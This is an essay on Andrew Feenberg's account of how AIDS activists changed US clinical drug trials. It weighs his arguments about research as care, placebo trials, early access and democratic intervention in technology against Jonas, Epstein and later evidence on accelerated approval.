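# Andrew Feenberg on AIDS activism, experimental medicine and democratic intervention in technology

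## How AIDS activists changed drug trials in the United States

Andrew Feenberg is a philosopher of technology who studied under Herbert Marcuse, the German-American critic of industrial society, and works in the same tradition, critical theory. He argues that a technology carries the values of the people who had the most say in its design, and he uses the term "technical code" for the features that build those values in. One of his main examples is the campaign by people with AIDS to change how American researchers tested new drugs. He treats the clinical trial as a technical system whose code patients managed to alter. He first wrote about the campaign in the essay "On Being a Human Subject" (1992), then in the books *Alternative Modernity* (1995) and *Questioning Technology* (1999).

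The campaign ran mainly from 1985 to 1991. Doctors recognized the first cases of AIDS in 1981, and by the mid-1980s they knew that a virus, later named HIV, caused it by destroying the immune system, but they had no treatment for the virus itself. Many of the patients were gay men in their twenties and thirties, and most expected to die within a few years.

### Drug trials before AIDS

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines, got its powers in steps, usually after a disaster. In 1938, after a children's medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required them to prove that their drugs worked.

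By the 1980s, a company with a promising compound tested it in the laboratory and in animals, then applied to the FDA to test it in people. Human testing usually had three phases. Researchers used a small Phase I trial to check for toxic effects and find a usable dose, a larger Phase II trial to test whether the drug worked, and a still larger Phase III trial to compare it with other treatments. The FDA then decided whether to approve the drug, with advice from outside experts. According to Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996), this report's fullest source on the AIDS campaign, the whole process typically took six to eight years.

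The later phases relied on the randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group so that they can credit a difference in outcome to the treatment. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might pick the healthier patients and make the drug look better than it was. Where no standard treatment existed, the comparison group usually took a placebo, an inert pill that looked like the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which, so their hopes could not influence the results. Investigators also set entry criteria to select patients who had no other serious disease, took no other medication and had laboratory values within set limits, because differences in any of these might confuse the comparison.

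Doctors need a justification for giving a sick person a placebo. *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* (National Research Council, 1993) quotes the British statistician A. Bradford Hill, who held that doctors could randomize a patient only if they did not know which treatment was better. Ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise. To preserve it, investigators did not see the data as they came in. An independent board examined the data instead and could halt the trial once the answer was clear.

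Another set of rules protected the subjects. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published a list of experiments that had endangered patients without their knowledge. A few years later the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had withheld treatment for syphilis from some 400 Black sharecroppers to watch the disease run its course. Congress created a national commission in 1974, and research institutions had to set up review boards to vet each study in advance.

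These rules responded to real abuses, and they assumed that taking part in an experiment was a burden that researchers were tempted to place on the poor and uneducated. Nobody had planned for thousands of people who were likely to die soon and wanted to take the risk. Under the FDA's "compassionate use" procedure, a doctor had to request an unapproved drug for one patient at a time. Otherwise the agency considered licensing a dangerous drug a worse mistake than holding back a useful one, which makes sense for a sedative but much less obviously for a fatal disease with no treatment. Investigators sometimes protected people by excluding them. Until 1986 they routinely kept women of childbearing age out of trials for fear of harming a fetus.

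### The AZT trial

AZT was a failed cancer drug from the early 1960s. In February 1985 a researcher at the National Cancer Institute found that it blocked an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself. In the six-week Phase I trial that followed, the drug kept the virus from replicating in 15 of 19 patients. These results convinced John James, a former computer programmer who had just started the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* in San Francisco. In May 1986 he told his readers that an effective treatment already existed and that people would die waiting two years for it. The researchers disagreed. The trial had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that patients had improved because being in a trial raised their spirits and appetite.

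The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, paid for the Phase II trial that was meant to settle the matter. Investigators enrolled 282 people with AIDS or symptoms of it, gave AZT to 145 and a placebo to 137, and planned to follow each of them for about half a year, but the trial ended early. When the monitoring board looked at the data in September 1986, 19 patients on the placebo had died (about 14 percent), compared with one on AZT (less than 1 percent). The difference was far larger than chance would explain. The placebo group had also had 45 new opportunistic infections, the illnesses that take hold when the immune system fails, compared with 24 in the AZT group. The board concluded that equipoise no longer held and that it would be unethical to keep anyone on the placebo.

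The FDA licensed AZT on March 20, 1987, without a Phase III trial. About a quarter of those who took the drug in the earlier trial became anemic, and 21 percent needed blood transfusions. Because that trial had ended early, nobody knew how long the benefit would last. Itzhak Brook, who chaired the FDA's advisory committee and cast its only vote against approval, worried that people with mild symptoms or none would start taking AZT with no evidence that it helped them.

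Activists objected that the trial could succeed statistically only if enough people in the placebo group died. The protocol also barred participants from taking other medication. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired the American Foundation for AIDS Research, called the trial "an insult to morality" and argued that investigators could instead compare treated patients with the records of similar patients from earlier years. Douglas Richman, one of the AZT investigators, gave a good defense of the placebo group. AZT had made no difference to infections for the first six weeks, or to survival for even longer. Without a placebo group, doctors would have seen mostly the side effects and might well have abandoned the drug.

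Before the trial had ended, there were rumors that patients were pooling their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug. Some patients in Miami opened their capsules and tasted the contents to tell which they had, since AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. After the company made the placebo bitter too, patients in Miami and San Francisco reportedly took their pills to local chemists for analysis.

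Investigators who tested the blood of placebo patients found few who had taken the drug. Sharing pills would also make the two groups more alike and so tend to hide a real benefit, which makes a gap of nineteen deaths to one more convincing if some patients shared. But sharing would have meant waiting longer for a clear answer, with the placebo group still on the placebo. John Lauritsen, a writer who rejected the view that HIV causes AIDS, argued that staff could tell from laboratory results who was on AZT and may have looked after those patients better. That would have made the drug look more effective than it was, and blood tests on the placebo group cannot rule it out.

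The dispute intensified when researchers began trials in healthier people. Trial 019, which tested AZT in people with HIV but no symptoms, put 428 participants on a placebo and was meant to run for several years. Community doctors were appalled to learn that participants could not take drugs to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the deadliest opportunistic infection. One man who discovered he was on the placebo began secretly taking an unapproved drug from the underground market.

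### What the activists demanded and won

By then such acts of defiance had a good deal of organization behind them. Martin Delaney, a business consultant who had helped smuggle drugs in from Mexico, founded Project Inform in San Francisco in 1985 to study the treatments people were already using. "Buyers clubs" imported and sold unapproved drugs. In early 1987 activists in New York formed ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which soon had chapters across the country and made the FDA its first big target.

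The FDA made some concessions. In March 1987 it announced formal rules for releasing experimental drugs to patients with life-threatening diseases, though activists thought they added little to the old compassionate use policy. In July 1988 it began allowing people to import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. On October 11 of that year, more than a thousand people protested at the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and police arrested about 200 of them. The protesters wanted access to drugs as soon as Phase I trials had shown them to be safe, and an end to placebo trials and to bans on preventive medication for people in trials. They also wanted trials to admit everyone the epidemic affected, including women, people of color and people who injected drugs, and insurers to pay for experimental treatment.

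The activists had allies on the right. The Reagan White House, the Heritage Foundation and the editorial page of the *Wall Street Journal* had long wanted to loosen drug regulation, and Project Inform worked with a conservative policy group on one proposal. *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* attributes the changes of these years to a combination of activism, the deregulatory climate and the urgency of the epidemic.

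The largest change was in expanded access, which gives patients an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, opposed releasing drugs widely before the trials were done. She argued that if patients could get a drug outside a trial, the trials would slow down or stop, which would harm everyone who fell ill later. Delaney argued the opposite in a 1988 speech to infectious disease specialists. He said that patients who entered a trial only because they had no other way to get the drug were already cheating, mixing pills and dropping out, and that this damaged the data. If patients could get the drug elsewhere, he argued, those who still volunteered would follow the rules.

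Jim Eigo and other members of ACT UP in New York developed the idea into a scheme called the "parallel track". Patients who could not join a trial, because they did not qualify or lived too far away, would get the drug free while the trial continued. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, publicly supported the scheme.

The first real test, a drug called ddI, did not settle the argument between Cooper and Delaney. Thousands of people signed up for expanded access within months, while the formal trial enrolled far fewer than planned, which seems to match Cooper's prediction. But the trial had unusually strict entry criteria, so many of the people taking ddI outside it could never have joined. The expanded access program had no provision for evaluating how patients did, and they or their insurers had to pay for doctors' visits and laboratory tests, which kept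 out nearly all poor people. In July 1991, an FDA committee still recommended approving ddI.

Activists and their doctors also ran their own trials. In February 1987, government researchers rated a study of inhaled pentamidine, to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, as a high priority, but they did not begin recruiting patients until June 1988. Two community groups ran their own studies of the drug. A network of San Francisco physicians compared three doses and gave nobody a placebo. The other group was New York's Community Research Initiative, where people with AIDS helped decide which studies to run and how. In 1989 the FDA approved the treatment based on the two groups' data, the first time it had licensed a drug on community research alone.

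Project Inform's study of Compound Q, an extract of a Chinese cucumber, went less well. Delaney began it in 1989 with 42 participants, no placebo group and no review board. Two participants fell into comas and, according to *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation*, died. The FDA intervened, then let the study resume once Delaney had set up a review board. He later conceded that getting answers took longer than he had thought.

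Activists fought the rules on who could take part in the government's own trials. At one New York site, investigators screened 150 people for a ddI trial and found three who qualified. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was losing his sight to a viral infection, could not enter a trial for that infection because he had already tried another drug for it. Activists thought such rules were cruel. They also thought the rules were bad science, because real patients took several drugs at once and doctors needed to know how a new drug would work in those patients.

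Several government statisticians agreed. David Byar of the National Cancer Institute pointed out that random assignment tends to spread patients taking other medication evenly between the groups, so trials didn't need to exclude them. His colleague Susan Ellenberg expected little from ACT UP's critique of the trials when she picked it up at the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, but she found much of it sensible. She invited activists to join her working group on trial design. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that called for broader entry criteria and a role for patients in planning trials, one by Byar and other statisticians and the other by a leading AIDS investigator.

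In November 1989, activists turned up uninvited at a meeting of the government's trial network. By July 1990, Fauci had announced that they would have representatives on all the network's committees. A patients' group within the network later held two seats on the executive committee, and every trial site had to set up a community advisory board.

Making the trials more representative proved harder. In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of adult AIDS patients but only 20 percent of subjects in the government's trials. At the end of 1991 women still made up less than 7 percent of participants.

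### How the activists gained credibility

Epstein, a sociologist, argues that scientists listened to the activists because the activists had gained credibility, which he defines as the ability to win support for a claim and to come across as someone entitled to make it. In his account, they gained it by developing lay expertise, technical competence that people without credentials acquire and get experts to recognize. He drew on interviews with researchers, activists and officials, and on archives, journals and the activist press. He is open about his sympathy for the movement. He also thanks Feenberg among the colleagues with whom he discussed the work, so the two men's accounts are not entirely independent.

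The activists began by learning the technical language. Mark Harrington of ACT UP in New York, who had studied German critical theory at Harvard, stayed up one night listing the scientific and bureaucratic words he did not know, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein in San Francisco read one stack of papers about ten times before it made sense. She went to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, but found that researchers took her questions seriously, if reluctantly, once she could discuss the science.

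Researchers also needed activists' knowledge of what patients would accept, because a trial fails if patients will not join it or follow its rules. Once activists had established themselves as the patients' representatives, investigators had to deal with them. Activists were also good at making moral and scientific arguments together. Broader entry criteria, for example, were fairer to patients and gave results that applied to more of the people who would take the drug.

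Finally, the activists took sides in arguments that experts were already having. In 1983 the Yale physician Alvan Feinstein had distinguished "fastidious" trials, with uniform patients and clean data, from "pragmatic" ones that resembled ordinary practice. The activists backed the pragmatic side, and their support was decisive. The existing split among experts somewhat limits how much can be credited to lay expertise alone. The activists won on entry criteria, where Byar and Ellenberg already agreed with them, but changed their position on placebos. Byar continued to insist that a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to a useful answer, and by 1991 Eigo, who had once seen no need for placebos at all, accepted them in some short trials.

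Learning the science changed the activists. Harrington recalled that after he and others testified before a federal committee in early 1989, they were "sort of inside/outside" and had lost some innocence, because they would now share responsibility for what happened. Epstein sees a tension between activists who wanted to live by the movement's values and those who wanted results from the existing system, and he traces later splits in the organizations to it. Activists also disagreed about the science. Project Inform promoted early treatment with AZT, while the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper, called the drug a poison.

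The activists were also not typical of people with AIDS. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP in New York, 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white and 35 percent had done some postgraduate study, and most members did not have HIV. Donald Abrams, a San Francisco researcher, asked what right the activists had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too. Michelle Roland, who had been a leading treatment activist in San Francisco, later said she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists, who were "a subset of people with AIDS."

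## Feenberg's argument about experimental treatment of incurable disease

Before he wrote about AIDS, Feenberg worked with people who had another incurable disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as director of humanities programs from 1980 to 1982 at the Center for Neurologic Study in La Jolla, California, which studies ALS. The disease kills the nerve cells that control the muscles. Patients gradually lose the ability to move, speak and swallow, and most die within a few years because they can no longer breathe. In 1980 neurologists had no drug that slowed the disease.

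Feenberg's *Selected Articles* lists a second version of his 1992 essay, which appeared that year in a medical handbook on ALS as "Experimental Treatment of Incurable Disease: Resolving the Ethical Dilemma". He then reworked the essay for *Alternative Modernity*. The ALS connection helps explain why he treats AIDS patients mainly as incurably ill people who happened to be organized. In a later exchange with the philosopher Gerald Doppelt, he wrote that the gay rights movement "coincidentally" allowed the terminally ill to assert their rights in medicine.

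### Research as a form of care

Feenberg restated the argument briefly in two later pieces, and Doppelt's *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* covers the 1995 chapter in more detail. The steps below come from these summaries.

Doctors try both to cure people and to care for them, but Feenberg (1992), in *Subversive Rationalization*, argues that medicine has become so technical that care is now only a side effect of treatment. Doctors manage patients, who are more or less "compliant". Most people can put up with this if the treatment works, but a person with ALS in 1980 or AIDS in 1985 had no effective treatment that could provide care as a side effect.

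Feenberg next argues that patients with incurable diseases still have a claim on medicine. As Doppelt reconstructs it, the claim rests on the profession's own ethics, since doctors regard care as part of their calling, so Feenberg doesn't need a moral principle that doctors might reject. He thinks reformers can change a profession by pointing out where its technical code conflicts with its ethical code. This is a good way to argue with doctors, but it only establishes that they owe dying people some kind of care.

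Feenberg argues that clinical research is one way for a technological medicine to "care for those it cannot yet cure". According to Doppelt, he supports this claim with evidence that patients benefit from being socially involved in trials and other medical practices, even when nobody can cure them. Presumably he means that someone in a trial sees specialists regularly, has something to do about the illness and belongs to a common effort against it.

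Some evidence counts against a strong version of this claim. In a 2008 Cochrane review, Gunn Vist and colleagues compared people in randomized trials with similar patients who received similar treatment elsewhere, and found that the two groups did about equally well. But the review mostly covered medical outcomes, and Feenberg is also talking about what participation means to people whom no available treatment will save.

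If research can be a form of care, a rule that keeps patients out of research can deprive them of care. In *Alternative Modernity*, Feenberg accepts that the rules for medical experiments gave subjects basic protection from exploitation. But he objects that the experiments otherwise served only scientific research and product testing, and that nobody took account of dying patients who wanted to take part. He calls the limits on access paternalistic because officials and doctors imposed them for the patients' own good.

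Feenberg concludes that good medicine will "design experiments that serve patients while simultaneously serving science", but he still regards new knowledge as the main purpose of an experiment. Doppelt points out that this is a modest position. Feenberg doesn't claim that dying people have a moral right to experimental drugs, and his argument doesn't support someone who wants to join a trial of a skin rash cream.

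Feenberg bases his view that one trial can serve both purposes on a general thesis about technology, underdetermination, which holds that technical principles leave several workable designs open and that social choices settle which is built. In a trade-off, he argues, more of one thing means less of another, but a clever design can meet several demands at once. His favorite illustration is child labor in nineteenth-century England. Factory owners said that industry could not do without it, but after Parliament restricted it, industry adapted and later depended on better-educated workers.

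The thesis makes it reasonable to look for a better trial design, but it can't guarantee that one exists in a particular case. In the AIDS campaign, broader entry criteria served both patients and science, but the AZT trial gave a clear answer quickly only because so many people on the placebo died. Feenberg acknowledges that wider access can conflict with the search for a cure, so the disagreement is over how often it does.

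Feenberg calls what the patients had at stake "participant interests", meaning the interests people acquire by being involved in a technical system as patients, users or workers. A healthy person has no particular interest in the entry criteria for ALS trials, but acquires a strong one after being diagnosed with ALS and shares it with everyone else who has the disease. Feenberg considers these interests more than personal preferences because they arise from the way the system can help or harm the people in it. People may also have such interests without knowing it, for example when only health professionals can see the long-term effects of what they are doing. Doppelt objects that this account doesn't tell us which interests should prevail when they conflict.

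The subtitle of Feenberg's *On Being a Human Subject* (1992) begins with "Interest and Obligation". The interest is the patient's stake in taking part in research, and the obligation is what medicine owes to people it can't cure. Research ethics already recognized an obligation to protect subjects from harm. Feenberg adds an obligation to accommodate, where possible, people who want to be subjects.

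### Jonas on turning a person into a thing

In a 1969 essay on human experimentation, the philosopher Hans Jonas had considered the opposite situation, in which researchers need subjects and have to persuade people to volunteer.

It troubled Jonas that an experiment makes the subject a passive thing, a sample that somebody else acts on. This troubled him more than the use of people as a means to an end, which employers and armies also practice. Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing* quotes his description of this as an "infringement of a primary inviolability", which only values of comparable dignity can justify. The article also quotes his reminder that an experiment on a human being is a real and definitive dealing with that person. The subject has to live with the consequences of what the researcher does to test a hypothesis.

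Jonas thought that consent alone could not put this right. Subjects stop being mere things when they understand the purpose of the research and adopt it as their own. He therefore wanted researchers to recruit first from the people best able to do that, starting with themselves. Sick people should come last, because they depend on their doctors and are easy to pressure. Researchers should ask them to take part only in studies of their own disease. He didn't accept urgency as an excuse for lowering these standards, because he considered medical progress a worthy but optional goal and thought society could survive if it came more slowly.

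Feenberg shares Jonas's complaint that medicine turns people into objects, but Jonas wanted researchers to be reluctant to approach the sick, whereas Feenberg wants them to change their experiments so that sick people can take part on better terms. Their views are closest on the AIDS activist who had learned the science, believed in a trial and then joined it, because such a person fits Jonas's description of a proper subject better than most volunteers do. But Jonas was mainly concerned with when researchers may ask people to take part, and his principles offer little to those who ask to join and are turned away.

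HIV research has since moved closer to the situation Jonas had in mind. Researchers looking for a cure now recruit people whose drugs keep them well and who may have a lot to lose if something goes wrong. On Feenberg's argument, these people have little reason to volunteer, since medicine can already treat them. If they volunteer for the sake of others, they are doing what Jonas hoped subjects would do.

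### An ALS patient and a placebo

Suppose that in 1992 a 55-year-old woman has ALS. Her hands are weak and her speech has begun to slur. A neurologist tells her about a year-long trial of a new drug. Half of the participants will get a placebo, none may take another experimental drug, and the company has no plans to supply the drug after the trial.

Under the ordinary rules, a review board checks that experts don't know whether the drug works and that the consent form explains the placebo. The woman then decides for herself whether to join the trial. If she has had the disease for too long to meet the entry criteria, the investigators turn her away and owe her nothing more.

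Jonas's principles would permit the neurologist to invite her, because the trial concerns her own disease. They would also require the neurologist to tell her frankly that any useful knowledge will probably arrive too late for her, and to find out whether she wants to contribute to it anyway. On this view, if she agrees only because she is desperate for the drug, her consent is poor, even if she has understood the whole form.

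In Feenberg's view, a patient's wish to get the drug is a good reason for joining the trial. He could accept a placebo group if no other design would answer the question, but he would want the investigators to reconsider everything else. They could enroll more patients than the statistics require, give the drug to the placebo group at the end, and offer expanded access to patients who didn't qualify. They could also hold regular meetings of participants, which would help people on the placebo as much as people on the drug. Feenberg had a practical interest in such meetings, and in 1996 he was the main author of a paper with the center's staff on holding them online.

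The example becomes harder after 1995, when the FDA approved riluzole, the first drug for ALS, which typically extends life by a few months. Investigators then have to decide whether they can still give some patients only a placebo. *A Normative Justification for Distinguishing the Ethics of Clinical Research* (2021) traces disputes of this kind to a disagreement about what investigators owe their subjects. Some people hold that a physician has the same duty to do good for a patient in research as in ordinary care, which would rule out withholding riluzole. Others, including the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, think research and therapy have fundamentally different ethics. Feenberg leans toward the first view because he wants trials to provide care, but he can't fully accept it while he regards knowledge as their main purpose. In practice, investigators can often avoid the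 problem by giving everyone riluzole plus either the new drug or a placebo, which is the sort of solution Feenberg expects good designers to find.

### Do patients mistake research for treatment?

Many research ethicists would be uneasy about calling research a form of care because they worry about the therapeutic misconception, a subject's mistaken belief that a trial is designed to give each participant the best treatment. ASAHP's *Therapeutic Misunderstandings in Modern Research* notes that researchers first described it about four decades ago, among people in a randomized trial of a psychiatric drug. In such a trial, doctors may have to follow the protocol when they would otherwise adjust a dose. The national commission that Congress set up in 1974 thought the boundary between research and practice so important that it gave the subject a section of its 1979 Belmont Report.

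The mistake can harm dying patients. Someone with six months to live may spend much of that time visiting hospitals and enduring side effects, in the false belief that doctors chose the drug because it was likely to help.

A defender of Feenberg can reply that the care he describes doesn't depend on the drug working. A woman with ALS may know the drug will probably fail and still want the attention, the company and the sense of doing something. Many AIDS patients were also realistic about trials. The men in Miami who tasted their capsules, for example, knew they might be on a placebo.

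The reply is convincing for people who understand what they are joining, but patients as well informed as the AIDS activists were unusual. Palmer's *Autonomy, Desperation, and Consent in Experimental Medicine* considers the therapeutic misconception among desperately ill subjects. Palmer traces the principle of autonomy to John Stuart Mill, who held that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds, and notes its key role in American law on consent to treatment and research. The principle supports patients who want to take a risk, but much less so when their choice rests on a misunderstanding of what the trial is for.

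Expanded access may reduce the problem, because patients who can get the drug outside a trial have less reason to see the trial as their only option, and their decision to join is more clearly voluntary.

Better consent forms would not solve another difficulty with Feenberg's argument. If the benefit of a trial comes from attention and company, a hospital could provide these directly, without a placebo or an experimental drug. Feenberg's best answer is probably that a highly technical medical system puts much of its money and talent into research, so patients have to take part in research to benefit from these resources. This makes joining a trial sensible for a patient, but it is also a reason to fund better care outside trials. The argument for redesigning trials is stronger when patients also want a chance at the drug itself, though ethicists worry about that hope in particular.

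### Does early access weaken the evidence?

Future patients depend on today's trials to find out which drugs work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* considers testing new treatments simply by offering them to patients who want to try them. Every test would then also be an attempt to help somebody, but there would be no comparison group. According to the Catholic Health Association's *AIDS and Changes in Clinical Research Methods*, a report on a 1993 conference, several speakers said that research must be scientifically sound to be ethical.

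By then activists were divided on the question. The FDA had introduced accelerated approval in 1991 and issued formal rules for it in December 1992. Under this procedure, the agency can license a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that the drug helps patients. For HIV, the usual surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys.

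In 1993 the Concorde trial, a British and French study of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, cast doubt on CD4 counts as a surrogate for survival. Participants who took AZT immediately had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but after three years they were no more likely to be alive.

The dispute peaked in 1994 over Hoffmann-La Roche's saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. The Treatment Action Group, which Mark Harrington and others had formed after leaving ACT UP in New York, urged the FDA not to grant early approval based on the small trials the company had planned. It proposed a much larger and simpler trial, with as many as 18,000 participants, to find out whether the drug kept people alive. Martin Delaney's Project Inform and many other groups, which had fought for years to get drugs to people who couldn't wait, strongly opposed the request.

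The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995, and both sides could claim some support from what followed. A later trial found that the drug reduced deaths when patients took it with an older drug. But the body absorbed only about 4 percent of each dose of the original capsules, so early users got a weak version of the drug.

A trial of another protease inhibitor, ritonavir, came closer to what Feenberg recommends. Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group helped plan it. Investigators gave ritonavir or a placebo to 1,090 people with advanced disease, let them keep taking older drugs, and offered ritonavir to those who got worse. Within about seven months, 10.1 percent of the placebo group had died, compared with 5.8 percent of the ritonavir group. The FDA approved ritonavir in March 1996. The trial still needed a placebo group, but it gave participants more than the AZT trial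 had and produced strong evidence quickly.

Outside HIV, the record of accelerated approval is mixed. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. Later trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of them (43 percent), although the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that companies often finished their confirmatory trials late. That December, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that such a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In January 2025 the inspector general reported on the FDA's handling of 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three.

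ALS patients have seen the same problem with an ordinary approval. In September 2022, after patients campaigned for it, the FDA approved the drug Relyvrio, largely on the evidence of a trial with 137 participants. A trial with 664 participants then found no benefit, and the company announced in April 2024 that it was withdrawing the drug. Patients had been taking an ineffective medicine for a year and a half, and would have taken it for longer without the larger trial.

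These cases count more heavily against early approval than against Feenberg's proposal. Once a company can sell a drug, it has less reason to finish testing it, and patients have less reason to accept a placebo. Expanded access carries some of the same risk, as the slow enrollment in the ddI trial suggests, but the company still has to complete its trials before it can sell the drug. Feenberg's reasoning should lead him to care about the evidence, because people who will be diagnosed with ALS in ten years will have a participant interest in knowing which drugs work, and they can't yet campaign for it.

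## Why Feenberg calls the activists' intervention democratic

Feenberg calls the AIDS activists' campaign democratic, although nobody elected them and most Americans had no say in what they negotiated with the FDA. He bases this claim on a general theory of how societies choose the design of their technology. His argument about care can't establish by itself that the campaign was democratic, since an official could have ordered kinder trials without consulting any patients.

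### How protests end up in a design

The theory starts from underdetermination, an idea Feenberg adapts from the philosophy of science, where the Duhem-Quine principle holds that scientists never have a logically compelling reason to prefer one theory to its competitors. A device has to work, he says, but usually more than one design would. In *The Limits of Technical Rationality*, a chapter of *Questioning Technology*, he takes an example from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the late nineteenth century, sportsmen rode a bicycle with a high front wheel, which was fast and unstable, while people who just wanted to get somewhere preferred one with two low wheels of equal size. The two designs competed for years because they met different needs. The low-wheeled design won and got all the later improvements, so the high-wheeler is now easily mistaken for a clumsy early stage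 of it.

Feenberg argues that nobody can measure a design's efficiency before deciding what it is supposed to produce. This is his answer to an economist who might say that the more efficient design wins. The argument applies to drug trials too, since the defenders of "fastidious" and "pragmatic" trials wanted different kinds of answer from them.

A design choice is political if it affects who has power. Feenberg thinks that corporate owners, military officials and professional bodies make most such choices. He accuses them of steering progress in a direction that suits them, not of holding it back. Their preferences become part of the technical code, and people eventually stop noticing them. For example, tools and workplaces fit adult bodies because reformers once got children out of the factories.

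People affected by a system learn things its designers missed. Feenberg calls this "situated knowledge," a term he borrows from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway. People with AIDS, for instance, knew which trial rules patients would break. If such people organize and win, experts write their demands into a new code, and the next generation of experts forgets that anyone had to fight for them.

Feenberg uses the example of American steamboat boilers to show how this happens. Explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when regulation was first proposed, and 1852, when it took effect. Shipowners complained about the cost of safer boilers and pointed out that passengers kept buying tickets. Once the government required improvements, the accident rate fell dramatically. Engineers now treat a thick enough wall as part of what a boiler is, rather than an added cost of safety.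 On this account, a young investigator who writes broad entry criteria into a protocol may see them simply as good practice.

Feenberg calls this kind of change "democratic rationalization". The German sociologist Max Weber used "rationalization" for the growing role of calculation and control in social life, which he feared would shut people in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. On Weber's view, people can resist only in the name of something irrational. Feenberg thinks they can also demand a different kind of rational order. He accepts that elites can generally keep their position when new technology arrives, but people can also use the technology to undermine the existing hierarchy "or to force it to meet needs it has ignored". He calls either of these a democratic rationalization. In 1992 he called it "subversive rationalization", and he explains the change of name in the preface to *Questioning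 Technology*.

The "or" makes the definition quite broad. The activists forced the medical hierarchy to meet needs it had ignored, but they did much less to undermine it. At the end of the campaign, the FDA still licensed drugs, companies still owned them, and Fauci still directed the government's AIDS research, though patients now sat on his committees.

### The Minitel and two kinds of intervention

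Feenberg's favorite comparison is with the Minitel, a small computer terminal that the French telephone company gave away by the million in the 1980s. The company wanted to bring France into the information age by letting telephone subscribers consult databases. It feared that households would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. Some users concluded from this that they ought to be able to talk to each other on it. Before long, many of them used the network mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, companionship and sex.

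In the 1992 essay, Feenberg says both the Minitel users and the AIDS patients "hacked" the system they were in. He sees a similar oversight behind each case. French engineers thought of the computer as a source of information and neglected communication, and doctors thought of medicine as technical treatment and neglected care.

In 1995 Feenberg distinguished the AIDS patients' intervention from that of the Minitel users. The patients provoked a public controversy, in which they attacked regulations, demanded hearings and negotiated changes. The Minitel users carried out a "re-appropriation", modifying a technology by finding a new use for it. The distinction reflects the fact that a Minitel user could start chatting from home without anyone's approval, while a patient in a drug trial could not rewrite the protocol.

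In *El concepto de "Intervenciones democráticas" en la obra de Andrew Feenberg*, the Argentine philosopher Carolina Araujo (2020) places the patients' case among local conflicts, in which the people a technology affects challenge it after it is in use. She also writes that the FDA's concessions of 1987 to 1989 only legalized what the activists' underground networks were already doing. This fairly describes the 1988 rule on importing drugs, which came after the buyers clubs, but not the parallel track, which gave patients a new way to get drugs for free.

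The campaign therefore included some hacking, but the results were different from those in France. Chatting gave the Minitel a new and popular use. Sharing pills in the AZT trial could only make the data worse, and it benefited the patients as a group only insofar as it helped persuade researchers to negotiate. Most of the change in the code came from the controversy.

By 1999 the distinction matters less to Feenberg. The preface to *Questioning Technology* lists AIDS patients' demand for experimental treatment alongside women's demands for changes in childbirth, workers' protests over computerization, environmentalism, and the computer users who introduced messaging. He calls all of these "democratic interventions", in which experts end up working with lay people to transform a technology. In the chapter on technical rationality, he says movements to change medicine, computers and environmental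 practice show what democratic rationalization means. He discusses the AIDS campaign and the Minitel in the same few pages and counts both as democratic, even though the AIDS patients petitioned the authorities and the Minitel users went around them.

### Representativeness and expert autonomy

In *Alternative Modernity*, Feenberg raises two objections to his own view. Protest groups may represent only themselves, and lay interference may damage the work of experts, who struggled for their independence.

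Feenberg concedes that it can be hard to tell whether the outcome of a technical controversy matches the public will, but he argues that public involvement is democratic in another sense. Following the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, he holds that a democratic society should give people opportunities to develop their capacities. He concludes that any public activity is democratic as long as it respects civil rights. On this view, a patient who helps design a trial gains some control over her life, and this has democratic value even if no other patients chose her to represent them.

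Feenberg's work with ALS patients helps explain why he values this so highly. Araujo describes how Feenberg and the center's director, Richard Smith, organized meetings where patients could learn about their disease and support each other. They were reacting against what the sociologist Talcott Parsons called the sick role, in which a sick person gives up normal activities and concentrates on getting well. People with an incurable disease can't do this successfully. Some funding bodies ridiculed the project, and it lacked the institutional support to continue. ALS patients had as much at stake as people with AIDS, but they had no political movement behind them. For Feenberg, the AIDS activists showed that incurably ill people could refuse the sick role and get results.

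This is a good defense of the activists' right to take part, but it doesn't really answer the objection. By 1990 they were helping to make rules for everyone with HIV, and Epstein found that they were a fairly privileged group who often disagreed. When a few patients negotiate for all the others, they also affect how much control the others have over their lives. The test is also very easy to pass. The Heritage Foundation respected civil rights when it lobbied for weaker drug regulation, and so did John Lauritsen when he denied that HIV causes AIDS.

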